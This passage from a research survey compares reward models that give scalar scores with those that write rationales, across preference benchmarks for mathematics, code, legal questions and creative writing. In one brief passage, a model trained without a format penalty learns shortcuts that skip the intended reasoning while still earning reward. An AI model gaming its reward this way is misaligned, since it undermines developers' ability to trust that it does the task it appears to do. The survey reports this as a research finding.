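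4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

This stage produced about a million pairs. A second, automatic stage filtered the rest by checking their labels against language models and against reward models from the first stage. The two stages left 26 million pairs.

Filtering the preference pairs mattered more than adding more of them. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. In an earlier version of the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers also reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded and trained on those too, which raised the Llama model's RM-Bench score from 92.8% to 96.0%.

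A comparison with the first Skywork-Reward model shows how much extra training data can help. Both 8B Llama versions are scalar models, but the newer one was trained on over 300 times as many preference pairs. It scores 28.1 points higher on RM-Bench, 19.8 higher on RMB and 15.1 higher on human votes. In the matched experiments, rationales raised scores on RM-Bench or RMB by at most 7.1 points.

These scalar models write no reasons, but written reasons helped to make their labels, so careful reasoning can still improve them. Liu and colleagues compared three ways for people to check the same kind of data, starting from a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0%. The score rose to 71.4% when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1% when they also had written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2% when they had the notes plus search and other tools.

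### A second look at the answers

BR-RM (branch-and-rethink) makes each comparison in two turns. In the first, the model picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those notes and weighs them according to priorities set by the type of task. For a factual or technical question, correctness comes first, then method, then presentation. For creative work, the user's intent comes first. The model then names the better answer.

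Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per comparison. An attempt loses 100 points if it breaks the two-turn format, 10 if its verdict is wrong, and none if its verdict is correct. Both turns receive the same reward.

Jiao and colleagues designed BR-RM because they think a judge that responds in a single turn spreads its attention over too many criteria. They used GPT-4o to sort every sentence of the models' rationales by criterion. On code comparisons, only about a quarter of RRM's text was about whether the implementation worked, while over three quarters of BR-RM's text was about implementation and computational precision combined.

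The second turn improves accuracy modestly. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM scores 84.2%, compared with 83.3% for a version that does everything in one turn. A third or fourth turn lowers the score. On RMB, training data matters more than the second turn. Removing the only dataset with safety comparisons lowered the RMB score by 5.0 points, while merging the two turns lowered it by 1.4.

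Jiao and colleagues also removed the penalty for breaking the format. The model then learned shortcuts that let it skip the intended reasoning and write little more than a verdict. Average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 14B model. This suggests that much of BR-RM's accuracy doesn't depend on the full two-turn analysis, but it isn't a test of judging without a rationale, because they don't report how often the model skipped the reasoning.

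BR-RM's average is well above the 78.8% of INF-ORM, the best scalar model in the same comparison. But Jiao and colleagues left out Skywork-Reward-V2, which their paper cites. Liu and colleagues report scores that put the same average at 85.8% for its Qwen3 8B version and 91.9% for its Llama version.

### Where reasoning models gain

The RM-Bench scores by subject show that most of BR-RM's lead over older scalar models comes from mathematics and code:

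| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, scalar | 66.3% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 94.8% |
| RRM 32B | 73.7% | 91.9% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| BR-RM 14B | 77.3% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 93.7% |
| BR-RM 8B | 76.4% | 94.1% | 77.0% | 92.7% |
| RightDiff 8B | 73.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 92.4% |

The 14B BR-RM leads INF-ORM, a scalar model, by 15 points on average, and five sixths of that lead comes from mathematics and code. Its 11-point lead on chat is still substantial, though the chat questions also test correctness. INF-ORM is slightly ahead on safety.

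RightDiff shows that a long, structured rationale isn't enough to produce the large gain in mathematics. RightDiff and the smaller BR-RM both start from Qwen3 8B and draw on the same four collections of preference pairs. RightDiff's training also rewards rationales for finding the differences that a stronger model identified. Yet it trails BR-RM by 8.9 points on RM-Bench, and about 90% of that gap comes from mathematics and code. RightDiff first learns to imitate 50,000 structured examples, while BR-RM's training starts with reinforcement learning. The imitation may have replaced some of the problem-solving habits that Qwen3 already had, although neither paper tests this.

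JudgeBench allows a comparison with strong prompted judges. OpenAI's o3-mini can reason with low, medium or high effort, so its scores also show the effect of more reasoning by the same model:

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
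| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high adds 20.4 points on reasoning and 16.7 on coding, but only 4.5 on knowledge and 4.1 on mathematics. The scalar model scores highest on knowledge, where working through an answer helps little if the judge lacks the relevant facts.

How the scores are averaged also affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues give each subject equal weight, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs. With this weighting, o3-mini at high effort leads the scalar model by 6.2 points, but the lead falls to 2.3 points if every pair counts equally.

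RewardBench 2 shows a similar division. Gemini 2.5 Flash beats the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, on mathematics (81.1% against 77.6%). The scalar model is ahead on factual accuracy (84.6% against 65.7%) and on following precise instructions (66.2% against 55.3%).

### Long answers under one protocol

Scores from different papers often come from different prompts and test procedures, but two benchmarks from 2026 report their own tests of both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The first is *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), which covers answers of at least 200 tokens and often several thousand. In four of its five categories, the reward model picks the best of four answers. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels outside mathematics, so scores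 in those four categories measure agreement with these two models.

Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models, which they call classifiers, do better overall. The top classifier, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with only 3 billion parameters, scores 74.9%, effectively tied with the best non-classifier, GPT-4.1, at 74.6%. Both Skywork-Reward-V2 models score above 85% on question answering, where no other model passes 61.1%, but they come last on answers based on retrieved documents. This odd pattern could come from training data similar to the question-answering set or from two swapped columns in the results.

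The six generative models average 77.6% on mathematical reasoning, against 70.3% for the sixteen classifiers. Much of that lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 90.2%. GPT-4.1 scores 78.4%, slightly below the top classifier's 78.7%. All six are general models rather than reward models trained to reason, so their size and knowledge could account for some of the difference.

Generative judges trained specifically for evaluation did badly. RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 51.6% on the best-of-four categories and gave invalid replies 23.3% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge gave invalid replies 68.8% of the time. These models had learned to compare two answers and often couldn't follow a request to choose among four.

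In another test, the researchers planted one error at different points in answers of different lengths. The generative models' accuracy varied with the error's position and the answer's length, while the classifiers handled changes in length well. Classifiers also generalised better than generative models trained on the same data.

### Thinking on and off in legal judgements

The second benchmark is *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,331 human-verified pairs of answers to legal questions, mainly in Chinese. Five of the judges ran with extended thinking on and off. Thinking changed their overall accuracy only slightly:

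| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but the average gain is 0.6 points and each score has a standard error of about one point. Legal knowledge was the only category in which all five judges improved, with an average gain of 1.3 points. Their scores on extracting information from legal documents fell by an average of 0.6 points.

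Asking judges to write a rubric first didn't help consistently either. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered Kimi K2.5's by 8.8. The researchers suggest that model-written rubrics tend to list general qualities such as clarity and omit the legal issue that decides the case.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more, raising accuracy for all five models tested, by 5.8 points on average. Unlike a rationale, a reference answer adds information. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this difference with a judge that can look up reference answers and run code while it evaluates. Benchmark scores for such a system don't measure the value of a rationale alone.

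The legal study also trained scalar and reasoning models on the same pairs, with GRPO for the reasoning ones. It used either 6,000 or 39,000 pairs, with preferences based on scores from GPT-5.2:

| Base model | Untrained judge | Scalar, 6,000 | Scalar, 39,000 | Reasoning, 6,000 | Reasoning, 39,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 68.4% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 70.8% |

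The reasoning model scores 6.0 points higher than the scalar model with Qwen3 and 39,000 pairs, but 1.8 points lower with Qwen2.5. A likely explanation is that Qwen3 had already learned to reason at length before this training, while Qwen2.5 had not. The scalar version of Qwen3 lost that skill, and the legal pairs didn't make up for the loss.

### Which rows can be compared?

Most rows in the main table differ in base model, size and data, and the same model can score very differently in different papers. Liu and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 75.4% for INF-ORM and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Jiao and colleagues report 70.9% and 61.0%. When two models' scores come from different papers, a lead of a few points may therefore reflect only the test procedure.

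The choice of baselines can also make reasoning models look better than they are. *RightDiff* claims to surpass all open-source reward models, but the best scalar model in its comparison scores 67.7% on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Qwen3 8B base, scores 82.6%, which is 6.5 points above RightDiff. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also compares its reasoning model with scalar models from 2024 and earlier and leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

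The leading scalar model's scores should also be read with caution. The 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 85.8% across seven public benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for the 3B version. But the 8B model scores lower than the 3B model on both newer benchmarks, by 71.5% to 74.9% on Long-form RewardBench and by half a point on LegalRewardBench. Some public training pairs may overlap with the older tests, and a larger model could memorise the shared examples more easily. The 8B model may also have learned patterns common to the older benchmarks that don't carry over to long or legal answers.

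The closest match between a leading scalar model and a leading reasoning model is Skywork-Reward-V2 and BR-RM, both built from Qwen3 8B:

| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | BR-RM, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all comparisons | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| RM-Bench, style favours the right answer | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| RMB | 81.2% | 71.8% |
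| LegalRewardBench | 78.1% | 78.3% |

BR-RM's advantage on RM-Bench comes mostly from comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On RMB, the scalar model scores much higher, especially at picking the most helpful answer from a list (76.5% against 59.7%). The two models tie on LegalRewardBench, the only one of these tests on which a single group evaluated both.

BR-RM reached these scores with about 500 times fewer preference pairs, which suggests that reasoning can make up for a lack of preference data on some tasks. But the comparison doesn't show how much of that efficiency comes from the rationale. Qwen3 8B scored about 76% on LegalRewardBench before either group trained it, so training added only about two points in both cases. A scalar model trained from Qwen3 8B on BR-RM's own 51,000 comparisons would be a better test, but Jiao and colleagues didn't train one.

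## Does reasoning help with matters of taste?

Rationales help most where a reward model can work out the answer, as in mathematics. No calculation can settle which of two competent stories is better, and two studies of creative writing had conflicting results on whether rationales help. In one, adding rationales lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%. In the other, scalar models scored close to chance, while a model that writes rationales reached 81.8%.

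### Stories ranked by Reddit readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories for a shared prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Each preference pair has two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as preferred.

Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner appeared later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. Scalar models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered sets levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy.

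Fein and colleagues used the 43,827 pairs to train scalar, verdict-only and rationale models. The rationale models learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1. The best scalar model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreed with the readers 78% of the time, and the best verdict-only model did about as well. The rationale models reached 72%, and the best one in a separate comparison of model sizes reached 74%. Each score has a standard error of less than one point, so chance can't explain the gap of four to six points.

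When prompted to judge the pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the readers on only 70.2% of them. After training on the votes, the models without rationales scored eight points higher than that, while the rationale models stayed within four points of it. The rationale models may have learned GPT-4.1's taste in stories along with its reasons.

The training method could also explain the LitBench result. Mahan and colleagues trained a model to imitate GPT-4's rationales, and it too did worse than their verdict-only model. Their labels came from GPT-4's own ratings, so a mismatch between GPT-4's preferences and the labels can hardly have caused that loss. The LitBench result is therefore good evidence against imitated rationales, but weaker evidence against rationales in general. Fein and colleagues didn't train a model on its own rationales with STaR-DPO or GRPO, which usually work better than imitation.

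They also used only one rationale per verdict. Voting over many rationales might recover some of the loss, but probably not most of it. When Whitehouse and colleagues took 32 votes from their J1 models, agreement with human preferences rose by only 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 70-billion one.

The scalar model's success on Reddit stories carried over only partly to stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 of the prompts, and the scalar model ranked the best and worst for each. When 46 people compared these stories, they chose the one ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41% of the time. Some of what the model learned may be specific to Reddit, although stories by language models may also be harder to tell apart. The test did not include a rationale model.

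### A benchmark with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark built to measure taste separately from accuracy. Twenty language models wrote texts in English and Chinese across eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising copy. A filter removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, using a rubric that rewards originality and style. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

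The researchers tested seven existing reward models. Four are scalar, and the other three are versions of RM-R1, the reasoning model by Chen and colleagues that writes a rubric before judging a chat answer.

| Model tested by Ying and colleagues | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1, R1-distilled Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
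| RM-R1, R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The paper's headline comparison is 52.7% for scalar models against 81.8% for reasoning models. The first figure averages four models over two languages, but the second is one model's score in English. Averaged the same way, the three reasoning models score 64.6%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. Without the top model, their average is 58.1%.

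All three RM-R1 models write rationales, but the two 7-billion-parameter versions differ by 25 points in English. Something else must explain that difference, such as the base model or its earlier training. The top score is far above those of much larger prompted judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7%, so the test is worth repeating with the two texts in the opposite order to rule out position bias.

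The scalar average also includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics that was never meant to judge poetry. Its English scores match those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. But leaving AceMath out raises the scalar average only to 53.6%, so the scalar models do seem weak on this benchmark.

Ying and colleagues' tests of 14 prompted judges don't support their suggestion that judging taste may require a model to reason before giving a verdict. The correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without extended reasoning, scored 68.7%.

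### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories by Reddit users | Texts in eight genres by language models |
| Source of the labels | Readers' votes | Trained annotators with a written rubric |
| Training of the models tested | 43,827 pairs from the same forum | Various other datasets |
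| Same training pairs with and without rationales | Yes | No |
| Basis of the reasoning figure | Models trained to imitate GPT-4.1's reasons | One RM-R1 model, in English |

LitBench trained its models on the same pairs, so it isolates the effect of rationales much better than WritingPreferenceBench, which compares finished models that differ in base model, training data and purpose. The 29-point gap in WritingPreferenceBench is therefore weak evidence of how much rationales contributed.

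The results may still reflect a real difference between the tasks. A model trained on tens of thousands of votes from one forum can learn that forum's taste directly, and rationales from GPT-4.1 may interfere with that. The models in the second study had no such examples, so setting out what makes a text original or well written might help them, as rationales helped on unfamiliar questions in earlier experiments.

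How the labels were produced could also matter. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench applied written criteria, so a model that writes and applies similar criteria repeats part of the process that produced the labels. Reddit readers voted without having to give reasons. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a clever joke, while the losing ones felt dry. Such qualities are hard to assess with a list of criteria. Researchers would have to train matched models with and without rationales on both kinds of label to separate this explanation from the effect of training data.

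### Choosing the style a user asked for

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to different users. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A new prompt was then written for each answer to make that answer the best fit. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request from someone running a workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one.

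| Model tested by Zhou and Li | Type | Writing | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, verifier | Generative | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, EndoRM | Generative | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ranking all four answers | Generative | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, scoring one answer at a time | Generative | 33.0% | 41.8% |

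The scalar models do slightly better on writing than on mathematics and code, while the generative models do worse. Zhou and Li suggest that the length of the writing answers, which average 1,454 tokens, may distract generative models from the requested style. The last row can fall below 50% because a tie counts as an error.

This is weak evidence about rationales, because all four generative rows use the same general model, which was not trained as a reasoning reward model. The verifier and EndoRM also lose accuracy on writing, even though they take their scores from token probabilities instead of a written judgement. The loss therefore seems to come from using a general model as a judge, whether or not it writes reasons. The benchmark contains no human preferences. Its labels record which answer fits an explicit request, which is closer to following instructions than to taste.

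### Human votes against correct answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick and colleagues' benchmark, covers much more than creative writing, but it scores each reward model on both human votes and correctness. Whitehouse and colleagues report both scores for J1 and for versions of Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a scalar model with two that write critiques, all built from Gemma 2 27B. One is a version of Critique-out-Loud. The other, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles and critiques, then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

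| Starting point or baseline | Model with more reasoning | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | J1 8B | 56.4% to 60.3% (+3.9) | 54.7% to 59.2% (+4.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | J1 70B | 65.9% to 66.3% (+0.4) | 65.7% to 72.9% (+7.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | R1-distilled Llama 8B | 56.4% to 59.4% (+3.0) | 54.7% to 58.4% (+3.7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | R1-distilled Llama 70B | 65.9% to 66.1% (+0.2) | 65.7% to 71.1% (+5.4) |
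| Gemma 2 27B, scalar | Critique-out-Loud | 68.3% to 67.1% (−1.2) | 66.7% to 62.4% (−4.3) |
| Gemma 2 27B, scalar | DeepSeek-GRM | 68.3% to 64.7% (−3.6) | 66.7% to 59.8% (−6.9) |

In every row, correctness rises or falls by more than agreement with human votes does. The difference is largest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where both kinds of reasoning training improve correctness by more than five points but barely change agreement with human votes. On mathematics alone, J1 gains 12.9 points.

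The 8-billion-parameter models gain almost as much on votes as on correctness, possibly because the untrained model had more basic faults to fix. On the correctness half, the untrained model gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Fixing such errors would help with any kind of comparison.

The first four rows don't isolate the effect of the rationale, because the baseline is a prompted model rather than one trained to answer without reasons. J1 also wasn't trained on human choices. For most of its training pairs, a language model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the user's request, so J1 learned to spot answers that don't address the request. A model trained on human labels might agree with people more often, as Think-RM did after reinforcement learning on HelpSteer2.

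The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, scores 11 points higher than J1 on the same votes, so the small gains at 70 billion parameters don't mean that the models had reached the highest score that disagreement among voters allows.

The Gemma rows are closer to a matched comparison, and there the critiques make both scores worse. This may be partly because DeepSeek-GRM's scores are coarse, so two answers can easily tie. Adding the scores from 32 critiques, with a second model filtering out bad ones, brings DeepSeek-GRM to 67.2% on votes and 63.2% on correctness, still below the scalar model on both. Its critiques follow general principles and needn't solve the problem first, whereas J1 learned to write its own reference answers. This may be why J1 gains on correctness and DeepSeek-GRM doesn't.

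### Breadth and depth

If preference and correctness call for different kinds of reasoning, one style of rationale may not suit both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, tested this in March 2026 by reorganising rationales into small units, each with a principle, a judgement on that principle and a verdict. They then built two kinds of training example:

- **Breadth rationales** combine the units from several rationales for the same pair and remove duplicates, so that they cover more criteria.
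- **Depth rationales** solve the user's task first, then judge the answers on up to three principles in light of that solution.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3 8B on 9,000 examples with ordinary, breadth or depth rationales. A fourth, mixed version learned from breadth rationales on preference pairs and depth rationales on pairs with correct answers. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on 21,000 further pairs, rewarding correct verdicts. The breadth, depth and mixed models write rationales of similar length, about 700 to 820 tokens, so length can't explain much of the difference between them.

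Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions from five benchmarks into preference and correctness groups and averaged the scores:

| Rationale | Preference, imitation only | Preference, with reinforcement learning | Correctness, imitation only | Correctness, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
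| Mixed | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

After imitation training, breadth helps on preference and hurts on correctness, while depth does the opposite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two domains need different kinds of reasoning. But after reinforcement learning, the depth model matches the breadth model on preference and beats it by 6.2 points on correctness. Breadth alone therefore has no lasting advantage, although the mixed model is still the best on both preference and correctness. Reinforcement learning also made the mixed model better at choosing between the two styles. The share of its rationales with the intended structure rose from 73% to 95%, even though the reward depended only on the verdict.

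The preference group also contains much that isn't a matter of taste. The paper's example of a preference question that needs breadth is a question about Afghanistan, asked in Japanese, for which one of the two answers is in English. The breadth model identifies the wrong language, while the depth model focuses on the history and chooses the English answer. Anyone can check which language an answer is in, so the example is better evidence that considering several criteria helps than that the model can judge taste.

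PPE is the only one of the five benchmarks with labels that come from human votes, and the style of rationale makes little difference on it. After imitation, the ordinary rationales do best at 60.1%, followed by breadth at 59.5%, mixed at 59.2% and depth at 58.6%. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary model scores 61.4% and the breadth model 60.7%, and the published averages imply about 61.0% for depth and 61.6% for mixed. The mixed model's 3.7-point lead over the ordinary one on preference therefore comes almost entirely from the other four benchmarks.

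On PPE, reinforcement learning raised the ordinary model's agreement with human votes by 1.3 points and its correctness score by 4.3. Its training data included human choices from HelpSteer3, so the smaller gain on votes isn't unique to models trained without such data, like J1. The study didn't test a version that judges without a rationale, so it can't show whether any of these styles is better than an immediate verdict.

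### When people explain their tastes

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they think about their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who didn't.

In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike.

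Both effects have possible parallels in reward models. When GPT-4.1 explains why it prefers a story, it may rely on criteria that are easy to describe instead of the ones that won readers' votes. Writing breadth rationales is similar to rating every attribute, and it did not improve results on human votes. But similar results don't show that the causes are the same, and the jam experiment was small.

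The psychologists' standard also differs from the one for reward models. Agreement with experts is a debatable measure of taste, since a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *Introspecting about reasons can reduce post-choice satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead measured people's satisfaction with their own choices, and found that thinking about their reasons can lower it. Wilson and colleagues also accept that a change of attitude after reflection isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude could be better informed. A reward model has no satisfaction to measure, so researchers can only check its verdicts against people's choices.

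Wilson and colleagues assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysis, and that analysis can then disturb them. The biggest difference is that a language model may have no good immediate preference to disturb. The Llama model that Mahan and colleagues used had none until it was trained on labels, after which writing reasons no longer gave it an advantage on familiar data. The comparison with jam tasters therefore fits a model like LitBench's, trained on thousands of examples of the taste it has to predict, better than it fits a model trained on none.

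## Which judges and which comparisons gain enough to justify the cost?

A direct verdict takes a single token, while the rationales in experiments so far ran from about a hundred tokens to several thousand. Researchers measure the effect of this extra text by running the same judge with and without reasoning. Small judges gain the most, mainly on mathematics, code and pairs where the worse answer looks better, while large judges gain little. Judges that score answers instead of choosing between two often do better without a rationale. Most of these tests use prompted judges, so they may overstate the gain for a trained reward model. Training on labels can remove the advantage on data similar to the training set, as it did for the model that Mahan and colleagues trained.

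### Small judges with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can turn off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran the three smallest models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, using the same prompt and showing every pair of responses in both orders.

| Qwen3 model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average change in points |
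|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% to 83.0% | 44.5% to 46.6% | 47.8% to 48.1% | 51.5% to 70.3% | +10.1 |
| 1.7B | 86.5% to 93.0% | 46.6% to 60.1% | 71.6% to 71.7% | 65.8% to 86.9% | +10.3 |
| 4B | 95.1% to 96.1% | 60.1% to 78.8% | 84.2% to 87.7% | 77.1% to 96.1% | +10.5 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' results, thinking helps most on reasoning questions at 1.7B and 4B, with hard chat a close second at 4B, and most on ordinary chat at 0.6B. These results don't support their claim that hard chat pairs consistently gain most. The smallest model stays below chance on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so a judge can be too weak to benefit.

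Judging with a rationale took 1.3 to 4.3 times as many FLOPs (arithmetic operations) as giving a verdict directly. The multiple is low because the judge reads the prompt and both answers either way. The delay grows by a larger factor, because a model reads its input in parallel but writes a rationale one token at a time.

Developers could spend the same computation in other ways. For the 4B judge, thinking beat all of the alternatives that Jayarao and colleagues tried:

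| Change to the 4B judge | Gain in average accuracy, in points | Computation by the judge (direct verdict = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining repeated verdicts | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| A rubric in the prompt | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The exception is safety, where the 4B judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7B judge scored 84.5% and 71.7%. The safety rubrics describe a proper refusal and warn against refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out a developer's policy by thinking harder, so telling it the policy is more accurate and takes less compute.

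Thinking also made the 4B judge harder to distract. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, the judge gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, up from 83.4% without thinking. Thinking also raised consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% when the judge was told that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when a model padded out the wrong answer. In a test in several languages, thinking raised accuracy by 8.9 points, so the benefit isn't confined to English.

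In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose most per extra token in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, it rose little and sometimes fell. Larger models had less room to improve because their direct verdicts were already better.

### Larger judges

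*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with up to 38 billion parameters on answers to questions about images. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or clarity, producing 1,425 human judgements. In the half of the benchmark that covers reasoning problems, the two answers are either both correct or both wrong, so a judge can't match the human judgements just by solving the problem.

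| Judge tested by Xiong and colleagues | Open-ended answers | Answers to reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 59.1% to 61.0% (+2.0) | 62.0% to 65.9% (+3.9) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.2% to 60.6% (+6.5) | 56.9% to 70.7% (+13.8) |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 65.4% to 65.1% (−0.3) | 71.4% to 69.8% (−1.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.5% to 64.9% (−0.6) | 71.4% to 73.9% (+2.5) |

Both small judges improved, while the large ones changed little. The standard error is about 1.5 points for open-ended answers and 2.2 for reasoning problems, so the losses at 32B and 38B could easily be noise. The InternVL3.5 comparison is cleaner because both modes use the same weights. The two Qwen3-VL versions were trained differently, which may account for part of the 13.8-point gain. The standard prompt also asks for a detailed justification before the verdict, so these figures compare a short rationale with a long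 one.

Thinking helped the small judges assess each criterion separately. When people preferred one answer for accuracy and the other for clarity, a judge could detect the conflict or favour the same answer on both criteria. In such open-ended cases, InternVL3.5 8B detected a conflict 44.7% of the time with thinking off and 62.1% with thinking on. The 38-billion-parameter version improved only from 61.7% to 64.1%.

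Judging all the criteria in one pass would take less compute than a separate pass for each, but it can undo this separation. GPT-4o detected conflicts in 66.0% of open-ended cases when it judged one criterion at a time and in 38.8% when it judged them together, and its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 64.9%. Xiong and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to earlier judgements in the text influencing later ones. GPT-5's accuracy instead rose from 68.5% to 70.4%, so a developer would have to test single-pass judging on the particular judge.

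Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects in *Omni-Reward*. They collected 3,725 human-labelled pairs, each with a written criterion, and asked judges for a verdict either directly or after writing a critique. Critiques helped the weaker judges, but the stronger ones gained little or nothing, and some did slightly worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that strong models already do enough of the reasoning internally, but they don't test this explanation.

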